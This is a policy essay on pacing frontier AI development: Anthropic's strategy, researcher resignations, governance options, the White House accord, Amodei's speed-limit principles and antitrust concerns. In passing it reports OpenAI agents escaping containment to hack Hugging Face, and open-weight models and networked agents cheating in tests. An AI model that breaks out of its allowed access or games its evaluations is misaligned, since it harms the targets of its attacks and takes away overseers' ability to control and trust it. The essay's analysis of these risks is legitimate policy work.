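Amodei wants Anthropic to lower the risk from the whole industry compared with a world in which the company didn't exist, so his case for taking part doesn't depend on Anthropic winning. For example, when a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Something similar sometimes happens with customers and journalists.

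He also denies that a race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. In a footnote he adds that the method still works for a company that isn't in front, though less powerfully. If it worked only for the leader, Anthropic would have to speed up the field to improve it. He admits "a real tension here" and says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling it, but he thinks its record supports the strategy. He says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead.

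The mechanism is believable for practices that recruits can see and rivals can adopt without falling far behind, such as publishing a safety policy or letting in outside evaluators. Anthropic let in outside evaluators voluntarily, and Amodei notes that the White House accord then encouraged similar steps across the industry. The mechanism is less believable for going slower, because a rival that doesn't slow down gains an advantage. In CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, Bengio says that even companies led by people of goodwill have to do what the others do or disappear, so he thinks the only way out is rules that apply to all of them.

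Shaya Zarkesh, who used to lead Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, has applied Amodei's own test and come to the opposite conclusion. He published an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Zarkesh left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. Zarkesh argues that a company which considers itself the only one able to build AI safely has to stay ahead, and that this belief has accelerated the race and made cooperation harder. This is plausible, because a company that doesn't trust its rivals to handle a dangerous model probably won't trust them to keep an agreement either.

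Amodei's examples show that the race to the top exists, but not that it outweighs the acceleration from having a third company at the frontier. Whether it does is hard to settle from the outside, because we can see some of the practices that spread from Anthropic to its competitors but not how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. The people who know most about both effects work for the company or have fallen out with it.

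### Whether to work there

Employees face the same argument on a smaller scale. Jacob Coxon, who researched pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts.

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called this a hubristic gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company’s Slack". He thought rushing to solve alignment required extraordinary confidence that there was no better way to proceed, and he believed there was one. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American companies more realistic, though preventing a global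 race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies making the decision alone. Better safety work wouldn't answer that objection, because a company could be as careful as its founders believe and still have no right to take this risk on everyone's behalf.

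Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger still works there, which is a point in Anthropic's favour, since many employers would not tolerate such candour. But his reply also weakens the claim that AGI would be safe with Anthropic, because the person responsible for making it safe doesn't know how to.

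Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says his colleagues believe they must either stop and be replaced by less conscientious people or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. He chose to join METR, where he will evaluate AI companies from outside. He doubts that politicians will act while only the companies can see what is happening at the frontier, and notes that an intelligence explosion could begin without the public knowing.

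In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) writes that no company or country is prepared to build AI safely. He rejects the claim that any one of them must reach AGI first because only it will behave morally. Writing on 8 October to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work, he admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He grants that staff inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders, but he thinks their safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because those efforts can conflict with getting the next model ready to ship.

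As an alternative, Bengio invites people to join organisations like his own LawZero, which doesn't answer to shareholders. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. Bengio is making a version of the argument he rejects, since he thinks it is better for LawZero to build AI than for the frontier companies to do so. His version has the advantages that LawZero isn't trying to build the most powerful agents and doesn't need to sell anything. But LawZero is far smaller than its competitors, and Bengio says it lacks time and people. Only a slowdown could give it more time.

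His advice seems better for some jobs than others. A researcher like Coxon spends the day making models more capable, so it is hard to see how staying helps safety unless they have influence beyond their own work. Carlsmith is a harder case because he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). If he had declined, somebody else would have done it, perhaps with less care. But work like that shares some of the problem, since it can also make a product more attractive, as training on human feedback did.

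Another difficulty with a general call to leave is that a person deciding alone can't know who else will go. If only the people who worry most leave, the companies will end up run by those who worry least. If a large part of the staff leaves at once, it could slow a company down, because experienced researchers are hard to replace. Coxon's resignation made a vast number of people aware of the danger, but the hundredth resignation won't get that much attention.

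### Four kinds of builder

If someone builds AGI, the builder doesn't have to be a company. People have proposed at least four kinds of builder. A single project could be national or multinational, and the choice between them matters a lot.

| Who builds it | Loss of control | Concentration of power | Pressure to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful leading company | Less likely if it has a long lead and spends it on precautions | Great power for a few executives | High, since its rivals also think they should win |
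| A coalition of democracies | Less likely if it uses its lead to slow down | Shared among allies, but unequally | Lower between allies, higher with China |
| A single national project | No commercial hurry, but fewer outsiders to catch mistakes | Very high, in one government | High between countries |
| A single multinational project | As slow as its members agree to be | Depends on who has votes and vetoes | Low if the ban on other projects holds |
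| Many open or decentralised developers | Hard to prevent, because nobody can recall a published model | Lowest, unless one of them pulls ahead | Less to gain from secrecy, but more competitors |

Of these builders, only the careful company already exists and could start today. But by Bostrom's estimate, its lead would allow only a few months of extra precautions. The company would also have to give up some of its power after winning, and we can't tell from a good record on cheating or biological weapons whether its executives would do that.

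### A coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei supported an "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep the necessary equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to become militarily superior, while offering the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. He hoped its rivals would eventually see that they had more to gain by joining than by fighting.

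Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, attacked this strategy that same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He thinks the race to AGI is a "suicide race", which everyone loses as soon as anybody finishes, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. In his view, nobody is on course to learn how to control AGI in time, so the coalition would be hurrying to build something that would take power from democracies and dictatorships alike. He called it wishful thinking to expect that rapid scaling would leave enough time to solve the control problem.

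Tegmark wants each country to set safety standards for its own companies, which would let them build controllable tools but not uncontrollable AGI. When a reader asked whether he would support the entente if China clearly refused to cooperate, he replied that neither country would need a deal to hold back. He argued that an American company that built uncontrollable AGI would disempower the American government, and that the Chinese Communist Party has the same reason to stop its own companies. Once both governments had protected themselves at home, they would have a shared interest in stopping everyone else.

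This is a good reply if the leaders on both sides believe him, but it doesn't really say what to do about a government that thinks it can control AGI, which is the case the reader asked about. Tegmark and Amodei disagree mostly about whether AGI can be controlled. If the winner will certainly lose control, it makes no difference which country builds AGI first. But the argument for the entente has some merit if a careful winner has a reasonable chance of keeping control, because a dictatorship with a superintelligence would then be a serious danger.

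Amodei still supports restricting chip exports to China, but he now wants democratic governments to work with industry on controlling the pace, and the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety. This means the coalition would give up part of its lead to go more slowly. That makes losing control less likely than under his 2024 proposal, as long as the lead is big enough and the coalition is willing to give some of it up.

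Export restrictions lengthen the coalition's lead, but they don't necessarily improve safety, because they may also convince China that the coalition intends to dominate it. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a policy that doubles both the lead and the enmity between competitors leaves the leader no safer.

The coalition would share power less than its name suggests. Most chip designers and leading AI companies are American, so the allies would depend heavily on whoever was US president. Countries outside the coalition would have no say in a technology that gave its members military superiority over them.

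### A single project

Several people have proposed that a single public project build AGI, often comparing it to the Manhattan Project. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety* quotes Bengio as wanting to develop safe AI "like a Manhattan project", but one that would serve the whole world instead of war and domination. The MAGIC proposal of 2023 describes a multinational consortium that would develop advanced AI and whose members would forbid everyone else in the world to do so.

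Merging the American companies into one project would end the race between them and let their researchers share safety work. But it would probably make the race between countries worse. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that a rival country that saw such a project as a bid for military dominance might attack its data centres. A project can also continue after the reason for it has gone. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and carried on after Germany had surrendered.

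A lone project would have fewer outsiders to notice its mistakes. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security staff noticed the odd activity on their own side. A secret government project might be able to keep such a victim quiet, and no one like Benton or Coxon would explain in public what worried them. Outside inspectors could partly make up for this, if the government let them in.

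A government that controlled the only superintelligence would hold an extreme concentration of power, because it would no longer need the cooperation of its army, its taxpayers or anyone else who can normally refuse a ruler. A multinational project would be better in this respect because its members could watch one another. They would still have to decide who could give the system orders, and giving each great power a veto might leave the system unable to do much.

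The multinational project would also need nearly all the inspection and enforcement that a joint halt needs. Governments that could manage this could just as well agree to build nothing for a while, so a single project doesn't answer the objection that governments won't cooperate. They might accept it more readily than a halt, though, because each member would get a share of the result.

After briefing the Security Council on AI, Bengio recalled a precedent from 1946, when the United States offered at the United Nations to put the atomic bomb under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would be the first to leave the arms race. Governments today have one advantage over those of 1946, which is that no country has yet used AGI as a weapon.

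### Many developers

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, wants AGI to have no particular owner. He argues that AGI run by a single company or government would serve that owner's aims, and that AGI has a better chance of benefiting everyone if many people build and run it. He founded SingularityNET, a decentralised network on which different people's AI systems can offer services to one another.

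In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Joel Pitt considered it unlikely that any approach could guarantee safe AGI. They denied that this left only a choice between holding AGI back and developing it recklessly, and looked for ways to improve the odds. They suggested teaching systems ethics through extensive contact with people and keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow. They also recommended developing advanced AGI sooner rather than later, so their proposal doesn't help anyone who thinks the main problem is lack of time.

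Open development is different from decentralised control. A company can publish a model's weights, letting anyone download and modify it, and still make every decision about how to train the next one. Publishing the weights does weaken the company's control over the existing model. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio, whose research group uses open models, says they speed up research, including safety research, and distribute power to some extent.

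He also explains that anyone with the weights can delete the code that enforces safety conditions, or train the model a little more to remove its reluctance to help with a crime. As models become more dangerous, he says, it is impossible to keep them from bad actors, a few of whom may want humanity to disappear. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs even before anyone had deliberately tampered with them. This result reflects the developers who currently publish their models more than openness itself, but people would be using those models.

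Supporters of decentralisation usually answer that many good systems would keep a few bad ones in check, as in Buterin's plan for distributed defences. They may be right, but the agents in Vaid's experiments made one another more likely to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These were small tests with no penalty for cheating, and a well-designed network might reward agents for reporting misconduct, but it isn't safe to assume that a large group of AIs will police itself.

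Openness has mixed effects on the race. A company that must publish its discoveries can't build a secret lead, so it has less reason to hurry. Plan A makes companies publish their training methods for this reason. But publication also lets more teams reach the frontier, and any of them can decide to go faster, so a slowdown would need the consent of hundreds of companies instead of three.

Goertzel's approach deals best with the danger of a small group using AGI to rule everyone else, and it is weakest against an AI that nobody can control. It is also the hardest choice to undo. A government can break up a company, and the members of a coalition can change its policy, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are on thousands of computers. That favours keeping the most capable models closed until researchers understand them better, even for people who eventually want everyone to have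 AGI.

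## Who should set the pace and write the rules

Whoever builds AGI, someone has to decide how fast to proceed, and someone has to check whether the work is safe and have the authority to stop it. Each frontier company now does all of this for itself. OpenAI, for example, decided on its own when GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to release.

### If-then commitments

The companies govern themselves mainly through responsible scaling policies, which consist of if-then commitments. Each company promises to pause if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, before the required precautions are ready. These precautions include protecting the model's weights from theft and blocking dangerous requests.

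Anthropic released the first of these policies in September 2023, and by the Paris AI summit of February 2025 more than 16 companies had committed to similar plans. Anthropic argued at the time that governments should enforce the transparency of such plans.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended the policies in 2023 as a compromise with people who would not support an immediate pause, which he himself would have preferred. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers reached AGI soon and by their current approach. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted the whole world to stop making general AI more capable and building the chips for it. But he expected that campaigning for this might produce something much patchier, such as a ban on large training runs that left chips and algorithms free to improve. He thought a moratorium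 passed by Congress and tied to evidence of safety would probably be good, but one imposed by executive order, which the next president would probably cancel, would be bad.

If-then commitments appealed to Karnofsky because people could support them without agreeing about the danger. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help make a biological weapon gives up very little by promising to stop if it does. He also thought good regulation would be hard to design, so it made sense for companies to try something first and learn from its faults. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

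He was right that many companies would sign up. But companies can rewrite their promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to halt. Karnofsky had said that the policies would not be enough without regulation, and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than the policies. He saw a fairly low risk that governments would treat the policies as sufficient and not regulate further.

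### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaves the companies in charge of their own safety. The US government thus came close to doing what Karnofsky had worried about. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord's name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

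The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
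4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people running the controls, receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord adds no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The terms include nothing about slowing down and give no outsider the power to stop a training run.

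David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies signing a voluntary White House AI accord were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that the leading laboratories' existing controls don't always work. For example, the mechanism meant to keep OpenAI's agents off the internet failed before they attacked Hugging Face.

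On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team achieves little if executives can ignore it. The fourth layer could help, since the board committee would hear from the auditors as well as management. But the committee's members would still belong to the board of a company that loses money by waiting.

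### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had proposed something stronger on 12 September. As a first step, every frontier company would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training methods and finished models. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) says the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this step immediately.

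Embedded evaluators matter for pacing because a promise to go slowly means little if nobody outside the company can see how fast it is going. In an early example in November, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. Outsiders could not have measured this from released models alone, and a legislator deciding whether to slow the industry down would want to know it.

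The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The third step was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, including China, to the extent that agreement was possible and could be verified.

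The Toda Peace Institute objects that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks as large as those Amodei describes. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major leap in capability. It also wants a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would play a central part in setting the standards. This would give a say to people Amodei's second step leaves out. But the United States and China would have to accept the body's authority, and Trump has already opposed international control of AI.

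### Five principles for a law

Pressure for legislation had been building since the summer. In June Amodei called for compulsory testing and argued that government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called for regulation in writing, and that their proposals were very similar.

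Amodei's essay of 30 November goes into more detail. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, must examine the models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
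3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Including training and internal use is important because a power to block only releases would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Lifland supports the first three principles. He thinks officials will inevitably have to make contested judgement calls about what to block, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still prefers that to relying on companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

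The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a new, significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and building its successor with its help would take four months. If the company has to use its old model for the first two months, it does only as much work as it could have done in one month with the new model, so the successor takes five months instead of four.

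More generally, if the new model makes research *k* times as fast, a wait of *w* delays the successor by

*w* × (1 − 1/*k*).

At *k* = 2 the delay is half the waiting period, and at *k* = 10 it is 90% of it. The rule therefore causes little delay while AI helps researchers only modestly, and has most of its effect when AI does nearly all the work. This suits its purpose, which is to prevent a runaway acceleration. But a company could avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which makes them "significantly" more capable.

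Under the fifth principle, the government could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds if safety and security have not improved to match. This is an if-then commitment that the company can't rewrite. Lifland disagrees with Amodei here and sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues for combining methods of pacing in sequence. He distinguishes limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and direct limits on how much progress is allowed at a time. Limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but he thinks companies could game them fairly easily. For instance, a company might relabel research as customer service.

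Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as adding that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips to keep China from catching up in the meantime, and he backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose.

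### What Anthropic has done by itself

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it during that time. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists several other measures. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following, including some of the most senior capability leads. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, using its models for much of the search.

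Moving senior researchers is probably a bigger sacrifice than the 14 days. It leaves fewer people making models more capable, and the company learns more about controlling them. Amodei also calls the six-week delay "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he describes these measures as experiments and has not made them permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days he recommends as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals.

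Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but this is some evidence that a company can slow down a little without its share price falling.

### The bill that leaked

Six weeks before the November essay, Anthropic had been asking Congress for less. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic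 said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The critics had a point about the court. Even during the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage, a government lawyer would have struggled to prove an imminent catastrophe. Amodei worries most about a model that improves its successors inside the company, and by the time anyone could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, it might be too late to prevent it. Unlicensed evaluators are a problem too, because a company could choose a lenient one.

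On all three points, Amodei's November principles are closer to what the critics wanted. He now proposes testing by agencies or licensed organisations, an administrative process for blocking models that pose an "unacceptable" risk, and a federal law that mostly leaves the states free to go further. Either the backlash changed Anthropic's position or the draft never fully expressed it. Either way, the public learned what the company was asking for only because somebody leaked the draft.

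Sanders and Casar's bill, with its ban and its licensing department, goes much further than any of this. The main proposals compare like this:

| | Who writes the rules? | Who checks? | Who can order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible scaling policy | The company | The company, and any evaluators it lets in | The company |
| White House Accord | The companies, at regular meetings | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company |
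| Amodei's five principles | Congress, with some discretion for an agency | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | The government |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress, then a new department | The department | The department |
| Toda Peace Institute's proposal | A UN process, with the most exposed countries at its centre | The UN, regional organisations and independent assessors | An international body |

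### What the other companies want

OpenAI's public position is close to Anthropic's. Days before Amodei's September essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for compulsory national safety requirements, including independent assessments, incident reports and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He wrote that OpenAI would work with other companies with or without government support, and would advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Altman said that pacing doesn't mean stopping and that progress will remain rapid, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be".

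Altman has also said that OpenAI will delay selling shares to the public until it can "make confident safety decisions", whereas Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November. But OpenAI's support for compulsory requirements is hard to reconcile with its reported lobbying against compulsory audits in several states. A company may sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state laws, but it may also find it convenient to support a national law that Congress is unlikely to pass.

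In September, Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, and two weeks later he signed the accord. The two are consistent, because the accord calls for each company to make its own technology safe but doesn't call for anyone to slow down. He has also suggested that Meta might move some of its computing power from research to running models for customers. If a frontier company did this on a large scale, it would slow capability research without any agreement. Leicht notes the cynical explanation that Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs, so it would give up little.

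According to Parekh, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all welcomed Amodei's September plan within hours, while Huang dissented. The supporters mostly agreed to a general idea, and a voluntary slowdown would also need Meta's consent.

### Whether companies should pace themselves

Dave Karpf thinks the industry can't rein in its own excesses, however sincere Amodei may be. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose severe fines.

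Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work beside will eventually apply for jobs there, while those who earn the same will be living on money from people invested in Anthropic's success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic properly and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

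This objection is strong against evaluators who are there by invitation, but weaker against Amodei's full proposal, because his September essay already called on governments to require evaluators at the other frontier companies. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company that defects can put the public at risk. Karpf is therefore wrong to say that Amodei wants the industry trusted to regulate itself. A law could also address how evaluators are paid. For example, the government could charge every frontier company a fee and use the money to pay evaluators it chose.

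The small size of the field would still be a problem, because the people best able to judge a company's safety work will often be its former or future employees. METR, for example, recently hired Joe Benton from Anthropic's safety team. Benton left to hold AI companies accountable, so having worked at a company doesn't always compromise an evaluator. But an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years has a reason to soften criticism of it.

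A broader charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to make everyone run the tests Anthropic already runs, which would cost its rivals more than Anthropic. But a company that called for rules it didn't follow would look hypocritical, so critics could object to almost any proposal from a company. A better question is whether the rules would also constrain the company proposing them. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, would hold Anthropic back more than its own 14-day wait. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they wouldn't burden small start-ups, though they might discourage one from trying to catch up.

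Karpf would rather use powers that already exist. He cites Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could be much more aggressive in enforcing regulations and holding companies liable for the harm their products cause. That could begin without a new law. But liability applies only after the harm has happened, and Mowshowitz considers it vital but doesn't think it is enough on its own.

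Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, goes further than Karpf. Amodei says that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI, and Lovely replies that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people, "nor would they if given the chance". If that is right, voters should have decided whether companies may build such machines before any law let the companies continue under supervision. In his principles, Amodei leaves room for the public to influence how fast companies go, but he takes it for granted that they will continue.

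### The antitrust obstacle

AI companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. An agreement to release better models more slowly looks a lot like that. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, reported in September that competition lawyers in the United States were worried about this. The same week, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally coordinated a slowdown and made their subscriptions less valuable.

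The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration means that the companies want to protect their position from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

There is good reason to be suspicious of letting companies agree on how fast to improve their products. They could also use their meetings to keep prices up, and an outsider would find it difficult to tell a safety delay from a cartel. But competition makes each company afraid to slow down alone, so a law that protects competition at all times would also keep the race going.

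Legislation avoids most of this conflict, because companies don't have to agree among themselves if Congress or an agency limits the pace of development. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the subscribers who are suing don't object to companies asking for regulation. A company can also adopt a waiting period without consulting its rivals, as Anthropic did. An exemption would be most useful before a law passes. It could cover only particular safety measures, require officials to be present at the meetings, and expire on a fixed date.

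### What Washington might do

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a law would need many Republican votes. But Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate on safety.

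Leicht expects the government to try to slow AI down soon, whether or not it has a good way to do so. He thinks that if nobody has prepared one, politicians will shut down a laboratory or two, ban new models, or call in the chief executives and tell them recursive self-improvement is now forbidden. He argues that people who want AI to advance quickly should therefore support a moderate speed limit, because a severe crackdown is most likely if progress outpaces the government enough to frighten it.

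This is believable because, over the summer, an administration that opposed new safety rules still restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice. Amodei wants the power to block a model to follow a well-defined process so that officials can't make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Without a law, the president may still find ways to stop a company, but nobody can say in advance what would make him do it or what the company would have to show to start again.

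## What each way of putting the question implies for strategy

People who fear AGI have to decide where to work, what to fund and what to ask for while the US government is undecided. Their choices depend a good deal on whether they think a halt is possible.

A researcher who wants a halt has little reason to spend years studying today's models if she expects any superintelligence built with current methods to be fatal. She would do better to build the monitoring devices that a treaty needs, or to evaluate companies from outside and tell the public what she finds. If she thinks development will continue whatever she does, today's models are the best thing for her to study, and a job at a frontier company would let her see them before outsiders do.

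Funders have to divide their money between treaty drafting, public campaigns and alignment research. A funder who wants a halt would also refuse to fund safety work that makes AI easier to sell. A company that accepts the stop-or-race framing has to stop or admit that it is racing. Geoffrey Irving thinks even a single laboratory should stop. A company that instead sees a choice between different ways of proceeding asks how much of its lead it can give up to take precautions.

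A government that wants a worldwide halt needs China as a partner, so it has to avoid looking as if it wants to dominate China. If it only wants its own companies to proceed carefully, it can treat China as a competitor and restrict chip exports to give those companies some time.

Settling on a framing first is risky because nobody knows how much governments and companies will be willing to do. People who prepare only for a treaty will have little to offer if none comes. If a frightened president instead asks how to stop AGI development, people who prepared only for companies to proceed carefully won't be much help.

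### Plans for different amounts of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, starts from this uncertainty. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, matches each level of political will with the time it would buy for safety work:

- **Plan A** needs strong international cooperation. It gives the world about ten years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled rise in AI capabilities.
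- **Plan B** needs only the US government, which secures one to three years for concentrated safety work.
- **Plan C** depends on the leading company, which spends its own lead of two to nine months on the problem and then hands the work over to AIs quickly, in a way that may be "janky".
- **Plan D** is for a world in which hardly anyone in charge cares. A small team inside the company does what it can with a limited amount of compute.

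There is also a Plan E for worlds with even less will than that.

A research project can be excellent under one plan and useless under another. A method that takes five years to develop suits Plan A, but a team in Plan D needs something that a few people can apply before the next release. Greenblatt's list also suggests an answer to Bengio's advice that safety-minded staff should leave the frontier companies. If the world is heading for Plan D, preventing a disaster may depend mostly on the small team inside the company, and Bengio would be asking that team to resign.

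*AI 2040*, which Greenblatt wrote with five others, reuses the letters for the choices open to an American president in 2029. Kokotajlo described them on Lawfare's podcast, roughly from fastest to slowest. Plan D is to race as fast as possible. Plan C is to slow down by a few months, but never by enough to let China catch up. Plan B is to also slow China down against its will, by means ranging from strict export controls to cyber sabotage to missile strikes. Plan A is the verified deal with China, and Plan S is to shut it all down.

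Eli Lifland compared the plans in a supplement, "Comparing Possible Plans", and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the supplement's estimates. Lifland distinguishes Plan C, in which the leading company slows down voluntarily, from Plan C+, in which the government regulates American companies without sabotaging China.

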